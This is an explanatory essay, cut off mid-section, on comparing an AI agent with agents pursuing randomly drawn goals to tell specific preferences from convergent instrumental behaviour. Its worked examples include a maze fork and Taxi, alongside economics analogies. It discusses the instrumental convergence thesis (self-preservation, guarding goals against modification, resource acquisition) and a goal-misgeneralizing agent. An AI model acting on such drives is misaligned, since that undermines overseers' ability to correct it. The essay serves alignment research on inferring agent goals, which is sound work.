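# Using agents with random goals as a baseline for inferring what an AI agent wants

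## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in some environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a company's computer network. AI safety researchers often want to infer what an agent wants from what it does. A random-goal baseline is a way to check that inference. The researcher draws many goals at random, builds an agent to pursue each one in the same environment, and counts how many of these agents behave like the one under study. If most of them do, the behaviour is poor evidence that the agent under study wants anything in particular.

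The difficulty arises when an agent gathers things its task does not require. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys opened nothing and the detour delayed its reward. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to pursue keys, which are only a means to opening chests, though they allow that other objectives might also fit their agents' behaviour.

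Collecting keys would not have supported that conclusion by itself, because any agent that wants chests open needs keys, whatever its attitude to them. The surplus keys make the case persuasive, but most cases are less clear. Suppose a software agent with a modest task acquires more computing time than the task seems to need. It may value computing time itself, or it may value something else and have acquired computing time because having more of it helps with nearly any goal. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to know how often agents with other goals would have done the same.

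The target agent is the agent whose preferences the researcher wants to infer. The random-goal ensemble is a set of agents in the same environment, with goals the researcher draws at random from a probability distribution called the goal distribution. The baseline rate of a behaviour is the share of the ensemble that shows it.

### Environments, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a precise way to write down a goal. The first step is to describe the environment, which consists of states, actions and a rule of change. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the maze, it includes where the agent stands, how many keys it holds and which chests are still shut. An action is a move the agent can make. The rule of change gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and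 the action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call this structure a rewardless Markov decision process. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history.

A policy specifies the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an agent with that reward function values states with higher numbers more. This reward function may differ from the one used to train the agent. For example, the agent in the key mazes received reward for chests but apparently ended up pursuing keys. The agent's goal is in doubt because it can differ from the training reward in this way.

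A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If the agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows policy π, the value of doing so under reward function R is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance enters into the path. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Without discounting the sum can grow for ever, so one compares policies by their average reward per step instead, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) does. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on whichever of these standards applies. Real agents fall short of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which compared an agent's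 moves with the optimal ones in grid worlds, found that the agent strayed further from the optimal policy as the grids became larger and more cluttered.

"Wanting" here means only that a reward function describes the agent's behaviour well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine the assumptions behind such approaches and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their objection applies at least in part to a random-goal baseline, since its result depends on which goals the researcher chose to draw from, although the method does require the researcher to state that choice.

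Finding some reward function that fits an agent's behavior is also too easy. A reward function that gives every state the same reward makes every policy optimal, so any behavior is consistent with at least one goal. It is more useful to ask what share of goals would have led to the behavior.

### Final goals and convergent means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. Most people want money as a means to buy other things, while a miser may want it as a final goal. To an observer, the miser and the others can look much alike.

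The idea that AI systems with very different final goals would use the same means goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

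*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual form and name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, certain things raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. But he thinks the word "drive" is misleading. We would not normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, he notes, even though doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with many human goals. Convergent instrumental behaviour is behaviour that serves as a means to a wide range of final goals. A specific preference is a final goal that distinguishes the target agent from an agent with a randomly drawn goal.

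Bostrom's treatment of resources shows that an observer can infer little about an agent's goals from how much it collects. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, provided that doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. An agent that cares only about its home planet might harvest matter from far beyond it to build defences. Bostrom notes that in other environments, where agents have no easy way to acquire resources or rivals got there first, expansion may not be worth the effort. The agents with random goals must therefore be placed in the target agent's own environment, with the same competitors and the same difficulty in acquiring resources.

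In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) restates the thesis in a way that can be checked by counting. In his paraphrase, something is a convergent instrumental goal if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Philosophers disagree about what meets this definition. Tarsney cites Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that there are convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them, and David Thorstad, who argues that several formal arguments for power-seeking fail to establish their conclusions. A researcher studying one agent in one environment can measure how often the agent's behaviour would be rational there under random goals without settling this general dispute.

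### The fork

A very small environment, called the fork, is enough to show the whole calculation. The agent starts at a point where it can go left or right. Going left leads to an end state, A, and going right leads to a junction, where the agent chooses among three other end states, B1, B2 and B3. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters.

A random goal for this environment gives A, B1, B2 and B3 rewards drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0,1], so every value in that range is equally likely. The starting point and the junction have reward zero. There is no discounting. An optimal agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, which the one or two steps spent reaching an end state don't affect, so it goes to the end state with the largest reward.

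Say the draw gives 0.62 for A, 0.35 for B1, 0.81 for B2 and 0.10 for B3. The optimal agent goes right and then to B2. Had B2 come out at 0.50, A would have been best and the agent would have gone left. Over many draws each end state comes out best equally often, because the draw treats all four alike, and exact ties have probability zero. Three of the four lie on the right. Going right is therefore optimal for 3/4 of goals and going left for 1/4. One can confirm this by integration: if A has reward $a$, all three B rewards fall below it with probability $a^3$, and

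$$P(\text{left is optimal})=\int_0^1 a^3\,da=\tfrac{1}{4}$$

Turner and colleagues call this kind of figure the optimality probability of an action, the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the goal distribution. It equals the baseline rate when every agent in the ensemble acts optimally and there are no ties, as on the fork.

Suppose a target agent goes right, and an observer suspects that it wants B2. An agent that wants B2 would certainly go right, but so do three in four agents with random goals. The move is therefore only a third more probable from an agent that wants B2 than from one with a random goal, which makes it weak evidence for B2 and equally weak evidence for B1 or B3. It is also weak evidence that the agent likes the junction itself because it enjoys having choices, since most of the agents with random goals pass through the junction even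 though none of their goals reward it. If the target agent chooses well, the observer has learnt that A is not its favourite, which was already true of most goals before it moved.

### The steps of the comparison

For the fork, one can do the whole comparison in one's head. In a larger environment each step takes some work, and the steps go in the following order.

1. Choose the comparison groups. The random-goal ensemble is the main one, and a random-action baseline, made up of agents that choose actions at random and pursue no goal, is useful beside it.
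2. Predict what random goals will favour, by looking for moves that leave many ends within reach. The fork has three ends on one side and one on the other. For harder cases there are theorems by Turner and colleagues, and their measure POWER, which is the normalised optimal value attainable from a state, averaged over a goal distribution.
3. Choose the goal distribution. On the fork this was the decision to draw the four rewards independently and uniformly. A draw that tended to give A the largest number would have produced a different baseline rate.
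4. Produce the agents. For the fork this means picking the largest of four numbers. Elsewhere the researcher has to compute a good policy for each sampled reward function, or train an agent on it.
5. Calculate the baseline rate, and from it a likelihood ratio: how probable the observed behaviour is under one hypothesis about the target agent, divided by how probable it is under another.
6. Interpret the result. A high baseline rate means that the behaviour may well be convergent and instrumental. A low one leaves more room for a specific preference, but the researcher still has to ask whether the target agent wants the thing or has some unusual use for it.

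### Where the approach comes from

No single paper appears to set out this whole procedure. Its parts come from research with other aims.

The idea of averaging over goals comes from formal work on instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues studied what optimal policies tend to do when the reward function is unknown. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options available is optimal for most reward functions. These results let us forecast an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. With a random-goal baseline, we use the same forecast to judge behaviour we have already observed.

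Inverse reinforcement learning contributed a way to infer goals from behaviour. It starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. MacDermott and colleagues, who cite a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for the method, describe its question as which goal a system is optimising. Langosco and colleagues note that the behaviour may not determine the answer. Bayesian versions of the method therefore assign each candidate goal a probability and revise it as the agent acts.

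Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapted the Bayesian version to ask whether something is seeking a goal or only reacting. They moved a triangle around a small grid that held four coloured balloons, calculated how probable its path would be if it were seeking each balloon, and averaged the results. They compared this average with the probability of the same path from a "device", a mover that reacts only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. The average over goals serves much the same purpose as a random-goal ensemble, though the researchers picked the four goals by hand.

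*Agents and Devices* therefore also belongs to a group of studies that measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's choices. One is that the agent is pursuing a given goal with some degree of competence, and the other is that it chooses uniformly at random. In their example, a mouse must go left or right to reach a piece of cheese. A mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

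Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, come closest to the full comparison. One of their sampling methods draws a policy uniformly from all possible policies, and another draws a random reward function and then takes a near-optimal policy for it. They score a policy by dividing its probability under the reward-based method by its probability under the uniform one. The score indicates whether the policy looks like the pursuit of some goal, but not which goal. The fork has six policies (two first moves times three choices at the junction), so uniform sampling gives each a probability of 1/6. Each of the three policies that go right is optimal for 1/4 of goals. If the reward-based method draws exactly optimal policies, the ratio is therefore 1.5 whether the agent is heading to B1, B2 or B3.

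## Choosing the comparison groups: random actions and random goals

A researcher can compare the target agent with agents that choose their actions at random, or with agents that pursue random goals. Each comparison tries to rule out a different null hypothesis. With random actions, the null hypothesis is that the target agent has no goal, so behaviour that random actions seldom produce suggests that it has one. The null hypothesis for the random-goal comparison is that the agent has a goal, but most other goals would have led to the same behaviour. If random goals seldom produce that behaviour, it is a clue to which goal the agent has.

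On the fork, a random-action agent goes left or right with equal probability and, if it reaches the junction, picks evenly among the three exits. It therefore ends at A with probability 1/2 and at each of B1, B2 and B3 with probability 1/6. In contrast, three quarters of the agents with random goals go right, and they reach each of the four end states with probability 1/4.

Random actions are easier to distinguish from random goals when the researcher watches more than one run. Suppose the target agent goes through the fork ten times and goes right every time. A random-action agent chooses independently on each run, so it would do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An agent with a fixed goal makes the same choice each time, so the share of the random-goal ensemble that always goes right is still 3/4. The repeated runs therefore almost rule out random actions, but they give no more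 information than a single run about which goal the agent has.

Four patterns are possible, and the fork can produce each of them.

| Compared with random actions | Compared with random goals | Example on the fork | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The agent leaves its starting point | Nothing, since every agent does this |
| Different | Similar | It goes right in ten runs out of ten | It pursues something, but many goals would fit |
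| Different | Different | It goes left in ten runs out of ten | It pursues something, and A is the likely candidate |
| Similar | Different | It goes right in five runs out of ten | It has no steady goal here, lacks the skill to pursue one, or likes both sides equally |

The evidence for A in the third row is modest, because a quarter of the random-goal ensemble also goes left every time. With only four end states, always reaching the same one can't be rarer than that among agents that choose well. Getting strong evidence for a particular goal requires a larger environment, where agents with random goals spread across more end states.

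An agent's behavior can also differ from random actions without the agent wanting anything. A robot whose jammed wheel makes it veer right would go right at the fork ten times out of ten. Orseau and colleagues' "device", which only reacts and seeks nothing, is a stricter comparison than random actions because it can behave just as regularly as an agent with a goal.

The random-action rate also depends on how the environment's designer listed the actions. If the controls offered two ways of going left, such as walking and running, and only one way of going right, a random-action agent would go right a third of the time instead of half. The random-goal rate would stay at 3/4, since the extra control changes neither the end states nor their rewards.

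### Fixing the behaviour in advance

Both comparisons assume the researcher chose which behaviour to count before looking at the target agent's data. Someone who chooses afterwards can make almost any agent look unusual. On the fork, "goes right" has a baseline rate of 3/4, but a researcher who has watched the agent stop at B2 might instead count "ends at B2", which has a rate of 1/4. In an environment with a thousand end states, all equally likely to be the favourite, the agent's exact destination will have a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000 wherever it goes. That rate is correct, but any agent with a random goal would have produced an equally rare result.

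The same thing happens when a researcher looks through a long list of behaviours. Suppose the list has twenty behaviours, and 5% of the random-goal ensemble shows each one, independently of the others. An agent with a random goal then has a 64% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A researcher who reports only the behaviour that stood out will find a "specific preference" in about two out of three agents that have none.

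The remedy is to write down the behaviour, the conditions and the number of runs beforehand, defining the behaviour precisely enough for a program to count it. For the key mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the behaviour might be "picks up more keys than there are chests left to open". The program can then apply that definition to the target agent and to every agent in the comparison groups. If the researcher notices an odd habit only while exploring the data, she can still test for it on fresh runs, preferably in surroundings she hasn't yet examined. If fresh runs are impossible, she can apply the search she used on the target to each agent in the ensemble and see how often it finds something equally rare.

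### Random choosers in economics

Economists have compared behaviour with random choice for more than sixty years, and have found that random choice can produce orderly patterns. They usually explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises by assuming that people pick what they like best from what they can afford. *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (Becker, 1962) instead considers consumers who pick at random. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes a model in which the consumer is equally likely to pick any affordable combination of goods, and average demand still falls as the price rises.

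A small example shows why. A consumer has $12 and spends all of it on bread and milk, which cost $1 a unit each. If she chooses at random along her budget line, she buys between 0 and 12 loaves, or 6 on average. If the price of bread rises to $2, she can buy at most 6 loaves, and the average falls to 3. Only part of this fall comes from her being poorer. If she had $18, just enough to buy the old average of 6 loaves and 6 units of milk at the new prices, she would buy between 0 and 9 loaves, or 4.5 on average, which is still below the original 6.

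Becker himself concluded that the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational is equally good evidence that they behave as if they were irrational (quoted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking). In Sundstrom's (2014) reading of the paper, much of what the standard theory predicts comes from changes in what people can afford, whatever rule they use to choose within those limits. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not done without rationality, because he still assumed consumers who take prices as given.

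Consumers who maximise a utility function, a score for how much they like each bundle of goods, would not buy more bread after a compensated price rise either. Falling demand therefore belongs in the first row of the table, since random choice and purposeful choice both produce it. Peck (2004) notes that Becker's other kind of irrational consumer tries to do what he did before and is insensitive to price changes. Such a consumer would be steadier than the random choosers, but only from habit, like the robot that always veers right.

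*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) uses Becker's random consumer to measure the power of a test for whether any utility function fits a person's purchases. The test looks for contradictions. If she buys bundle x when she could have afforded y, and on another day buys y when x would have cost less, no utility function that rates more goods above fewer can fit both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this condition to contradictions that run through a chain of purchases. Passing the test shows little if almost anyone would pass, so Bronars simulated consumers who choose at random from the same budgets. His measure of the test's power, as R Documentation's *bronars* defines it, is the fraction of simulated data sets that contain a violation.

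Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, applied this measure to two laboratory experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner. About 75% of the random choosers violated GARP, compared with 9% of the real subjects. In the other, subjects traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it, and 91% of the random choosers and 44% of the real subjects violated GARP. The real subjects were far more consistent in both experiments, but their violation rates would be hard to interpret without the random choosers' rates for comparison.

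Andreoni and colleagues also explain how the measure can mislead. A contradiction can appear only where budget lines cross. If they cross far from the bundles people choose, the test will miss most real inconsistency, even though it catches many random choosers. One alternative is to build artificial subjects by drawing, for each budget, one of the bundles that real subjects chose there. In their example with two subjects and two budgets, uniform random choice produces a violation about 12% of the time. The artificial subjects produce one 25% of the time or never, depending on where the real choices lie. A random-action baseline for AI agents has a similar weakness, because random movement takes an agent to many places that competent agents would avoid and seldom to the places where they spend their time.

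Bronars treated maximisation as the hypothesis under test and random choice as the alternative. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's model of random choice as the alternative in this way. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reversed the roles. Their null hypothesis is that the consumer behaves randomly, and the data have to show that she approximately maximises utility. A random-action baseline works the same way when the question is whether an AI agent pursues any goal.

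The rules of a market can likewise make random behaviour look skilful. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. They replaced the human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers. When they stopped the programs from selling below cost or buying above their own valuations, the auctions achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, which an observer who saw only this figure might have attributed to the traders' ability.

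How far such a result extends depends on the outcome and on the details of the random behaviour. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some important market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the original model's assumption that traders draw new prices as trading goes on. Without that assumption, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the double auction efficient. Learning raises efficiency sharply in the revised model but lowers it slightly in the original.

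None of these economists drew goals at random, because none of them was trying to find out what a particular person wanted. Becker's random consumers have no preferences among bundles. Gode and Sunder's traders have costs and valuations, which limit their bids, but they don't try to make a profit. Bronars's test checks only whether some goal fits a consumer's choices. If he had simulated consumers who maximise randomly drawn utility functions, all of them would have satisfied GARP, so the test could not have distinguished between them. To learn whether a shopper has an unusual taste for bread, one would have to compare her purchases with those of consumers who maximise randomly drawn utility functions.

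### Random policies and random rewards

Xu and Rivera drew goals at random and compared them with random actions in the same environments. They drew policies using a uniform method, a reward-based method, and a third method that uses sparse rewards.

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) amounts to picking one action at random for each state and keeping to it.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) is the reward-based method. In their main example the rewards sit on transitions, the moves from one state to another, and each is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [−1, 1].
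- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) gives random rewards to only some of the transitions, leaves the rest at or near zero, and then takes an optimal or near-optimal policy.

Sparse rewards are a rough stand-in for simple goals, since they take fewer numbers to specify. Xu and Rivera also expect a policy for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because the next reward may be many steps away.

Sampling a policy uniformly at random gives a different baseline from choosing a random action at each step. On the fork, a sampled policy goes left or right with equal probability on the first run and repeats that choice on every later run. Ten identical runs are therefore strong evidence against an agent that chooses randomly each time, but no evidence against one that follows a sampled policy. The two baselines also differ in environments with self-loops, which are actions that leave the agent where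 it is. An agent that chooses randomly at each step will soon leave a state with a self-loop, but one whose policy selects the self-loop will stay there forever.

For a policy π₀, Xu and Rivera's goal-directedness score, or coherence ratio, is:

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{UPS})}$$

The denominator is just one divided by the number of policies, but the numerator is hard to calculate because it is the share of all reward functions that lead to this exact policy. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so a researcher could draw thousands of reward functions without finding one that leads to it.

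Xu and Rivera get round this by estimating the reverse probability. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin, draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and shows us only the policy. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came from URS:

$$P(\text{URS}\mid\pi_0)=\frac{\tfrac12 P(\pi_0\mid\text{URS})}{\tfrac12 P(\pi_0\mid\text{URS})+\tfrac12 P(\pi_0\mid\text{UPS})}$$

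The probability that it came from UPS is one minus this, and has the same denominator. When we divide one by the other, the denominators and the halves cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{URS}\mid\pi_0)}{1-P(\text{URS}\mid\pi_0)}=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{URS})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{UPS})}=G(\pi_0)$$

A researcher can therefore generate many policies by each method, label them, and train a classifier to estimate which method a policy came from. If the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of coming from URS, the policy's coherence ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

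In the fork example, each policy that goes right scores 1.5. Going left has the same total probability under URS as going to B2, but that probability is split among three policies, because a policy also specifies what the agent would do at the junction it never reaches. Each of the three has probability 1/12 under URS and 1/6 under UPS, so its ratio is 0.5. An agent that seeks only A therefore scores below 1, as if it were more likely to be acting at random. The ratio is high for policies that suit many goals. It is a poor tool for finding specific preferences because an agent with an unusual goal can score badly however well it pursues that goal.

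### What separated the two groups

To test the method, Xu and Rivera randomly generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The environments were deterministic, so an action in a given state always had the same result, and every state had at least one action that left the agent in that state. They drew sparse rewards and computed an optimal policy in half of the environments, and drew a policy at random in the rest. They then trained two types of classifier to tell the optimal policies from the random ones. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a policy and converts the total into a probability. The other was a small three-layer neural network.

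They represented the policies for the classifiers in several ways. One description listed the whole policy together with the map of the environment. Another gave the number of steps the agent takes before entering a loop, and the length of that loop. A third counted the policy's self-loops and its "out-arrows", the states directly reachable from those the agent visits.

Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Policies with more out-arrows were more likely to be optimal for some reward function, and policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network was not significantly better than logistic regression.

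The importance of self-loops makes sense. At least one of the four actions in every state leaves the agent where it is, so a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. An optimal policy has a reason to stay only where staying is more rewarding than anything the agent could reach by moving. Under most goals, an agent has reason to leave most states, so an agent that keeps moving looks like one with a goal, though its movement is little evidence of which goal it has.

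Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the same features to tell USS policies (sparse random goals) from URS policies (dense random goals) in these environments, but found both the features and the classifiers insufficient. This may be partly because their sparse rewards were not very sparse. They drew the number of rewarded transitions uniformly between one and the total, so on average about half of the transitions carried a reward.

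In environments with less structure, random actions and random goals became hard to tell apart. Xu and Rivera generated environments in which each action leads to the various states with random probabilities, drew 10,000 reward functions, and computed the optimal policy for each. The most common policy appeared only one to three times, so the distribution looked roughly uniform, and it stayed that way with sparser rewards. Deterministic environments with random connections gave a similar but slightly weaker result. If no action opens up more possibilities than another, the best action varies from goal to goal, so random-goal agents as a group behave much like the random-action baseline.

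However, this count of policies could miss large differences in how likely the policies are. If these environments also had ten states and four actions, a policy ten times as likely as the average would appear only about 0.1 times in 10,000 draws. A few hundred agents are often enough to estimate a baseline rate, because it pools all the policies that show a given behaviour.

### An intermediate baseline, and a test in Taxi

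Random policies can be too easy to beat. Xu and Rivera point out that if a classifier separates them from goal-directed policies almost perfectly, its probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 and the ratio becomes unreliable. They suggest splitting the comparison in two, with random goals as the intermediate step:

$$\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{UPS})}=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{URS})}\times\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{UPS})}$$

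The same split works for a hypothesis about a particular goal. On the fork, an agent that wants B2 always goes right, while a random-action agent does so half the time, so one move to the right is twice as probable under the B2 hypothesis. That factor of 2 is the product of 3/2 and 4/3. Random goals lead right 3/2 times as often as random actions do, and this part of the factor would support any goal-directed account of the agent. Only the remaining 4/3 favours B2 over a random goal. A researcher who compared the agent only with random actions would treat the whole factor as evidence for B2 in particular.

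Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions, and they considered exact optimal policies out of reach for environments this complex. They instead used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each state. They trained 50 agents on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each. This time the sparse rewards were actually sparse, with only 1% of states carrying a substantial reward. A neural network that took the environment's layout into account learned to tell the two groups apart with low error, which the simpler classifiers had failed to do in the ten-state environments.

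It was less clear what the classifiers had learned. Xu and Rivera tried them on agents trained with Taxi's ordinary reward: 20 points for a delivery, a penalty of 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and a penalty of 1 for any other step. The classifiers put these agents firmly in the dense group, although Xu and Rivera had thought they might score high because their reward is fairly sparse. They suggest this is because the taxi can collect its large reward only once, whereas an agent with random rewards on states can return to a good state repeatedly. They also altered some policies so that the taxi stayed put less often. To their surprise, the classifiers placed the altered policies in the dense group even more firmly than the originals.

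In a further test, Xu and Rivera randomly switched 70 to 80 of the actions in the trained taxi policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no longer seemed to pursue any goal. The classifiers should have given these policies lower scores, but they scored about the same. The researchers then swapped actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west, but still stayed put in the same places. The scores again did not change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put. They describe the Taxi experiments as inconclusive and also question whether their standard of incoherence was right.

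Scrambled policies make a useful third comparison group. A researcher can swap some of the actions in the target agent's policy so that the policy no longer leads to any particular outcome, then count the chosen behaviour again. If the scrambled agent shows the behaviour as often as the original, the behaviour doesn't depend on the outcome the agent is heading toward, and the researcher should count a different behaviour.

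## Why most goals favour the same early moves

A researcher who simulates agents with random goals might find that 75% of them go right at a fork. Theory can help the researcher check whether this result reflects the environment or a mistake in the program. In environments with enough symmetry, one can work out which early move most goals will favour without computing any optimal policies. In small environments, one can also work out how large the majority will be.

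### The swapping argument

The proof for the fork works by swapping two rewards. A reward function that gives 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B1, 0.5 to B2 and 0.4 to B3 makes left the best move. Swapping the rewards of A and B1 makes B1 worth 0.9, so the best move becomes right. The same swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. It never turns two different functions into the same one, because swapping again restores the original. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left.

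Swapping A with B2 or B3 works just as well. Each swap makes a different end state the favourite, so every reward function that favours left has three different partners that favour right. If there are no ties, every reward function that favours right is a partner of exactly one that favours left, which again gives a baseline rate of 3/4. The same rate holds for any tie-free goal distribution that treats the four end states alike, because the argument doesn't depend on the specific reward values.

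Turner and colleagues generalise this argument and use it to define "most" precisely. Their definition considers all the different reward functions one can make by rearranging a reward function's numbers among the states. One of two options is favoured "for most reward functions" if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the other. They extend the definition to goal distributions by rearranging which states get which rewards. The definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", since a tie is enough. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although, as Turner and colleagues point out, some may be more likely than others in practice.

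### Optimality probability and POWER

For an action a in state s, with goal distribution D and discount factor γ, the optimality probability is

$$\mathbb{P}_D(s,a,\gamma)=P_{R\sim D}\big(\text{some optimal policy for } R \text{ at } \gamma \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s\big)$$

The word "some" matters when there are ties. If A, B1 and B2 all have reward 1 and B3 has reward 0, left and right are both optimal, and this reward function counts towards both. An agent that picks at random between its best moves goes left half the time, while one that picks at random among its best end states goes left a third of the time. A researcher whose goals produce many ties has to choose a tie-breaking rule before comparing the simulation with the theory.

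POWER describes a state instead of an action. It measures how well an agent in that state can do, averaged over goals:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of following an optimal policy from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

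On the fork, an agent at A can only stay there, so the POWER of A is the average of a single uniform draw, 1/2. An agent at the junction gets the best of three draws. The best of n uniform draws averages n/(n+1), so the POWER of the junction is 3/4. An agent at the starting point can reach all four end states, so the starting point's POWER without discounting is 4/5.

The move that most goals favour sometimes leads to a state with less POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of goals. The first state keeps more ends within reach, but going there is a detour for most goals. POWER depends on how much an agent stands to gain, while the baseline rate depends only on how often a move is best. Researchers predicting a baseline rate should therefore calculate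 the optimality probability and treat POWER as a rough guide.

### When one move contains a copy of another

To apply the swapping argument to a larger environment, one has to find a suitable swap. Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visits, meaning how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. Their Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that an agent could take in state s. The main condition is that a contains a copy of a′. In other words, one can swap states in pairs, leaving the rest alone, so that every pattern of visits available after a′ becomes a pattern available after a. The proposition has two parts, each with a further condition:

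- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′ does, for most goal distributions with bounded rewards.
- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an action with identical effects, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most goal distributions.

Both parts hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1. Suppose a also offers a pattern of visits outside the copy, and some reward function makes that pattern uniquely best. Then, at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, a′ loses the vote for at least one goal distribution, so it can't match a in the same sense.

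The fork looks like an obvious case, but it fails the copy condition whenever γ is below 1. Going left takes the agent to A in one step, while each of the B states is two steps away, so no swap can match the timing. The delay also changes the baseline rate. With zero reward at the junction, an agent goes right only if γ times the best B reward exceeds the reward of A. The best B reward averages 3/4, and the probability that a uniform draw for A falls below some number between 0 and 1 is that number, so

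$$P(\text{right is optimal})=\gamma\cdot\mathbb{E}[\max(B_1,B_2,B_3)]=\tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$$

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, right is optimal for 67.5% of goals. At γ = 2/3, each move is optimal for half of goals, and below that left is optimal for most. If we add an empty passage on the left, so that A is also two steps away, the copy condition holds. The swap exchanges the passage with the junction and A with B1. Right is then optimal for 3/4 of goals at any discount factor above zero.

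A researcher can check a simulation against these figures. With 1,000 random goals and no discounting, about 750 agents should go right, and chance will seldom move the count by more than 30 either way. A count of 675 would suggest that someone had left the discount factor at 0.9.

### Where agents end up without discounting

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, and a one-step difference in timing is enough to make a copy inexact. Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. For these agents, only the share of time they spend in each state in the long run matters. An agent might stay in one state forever or circle among several.

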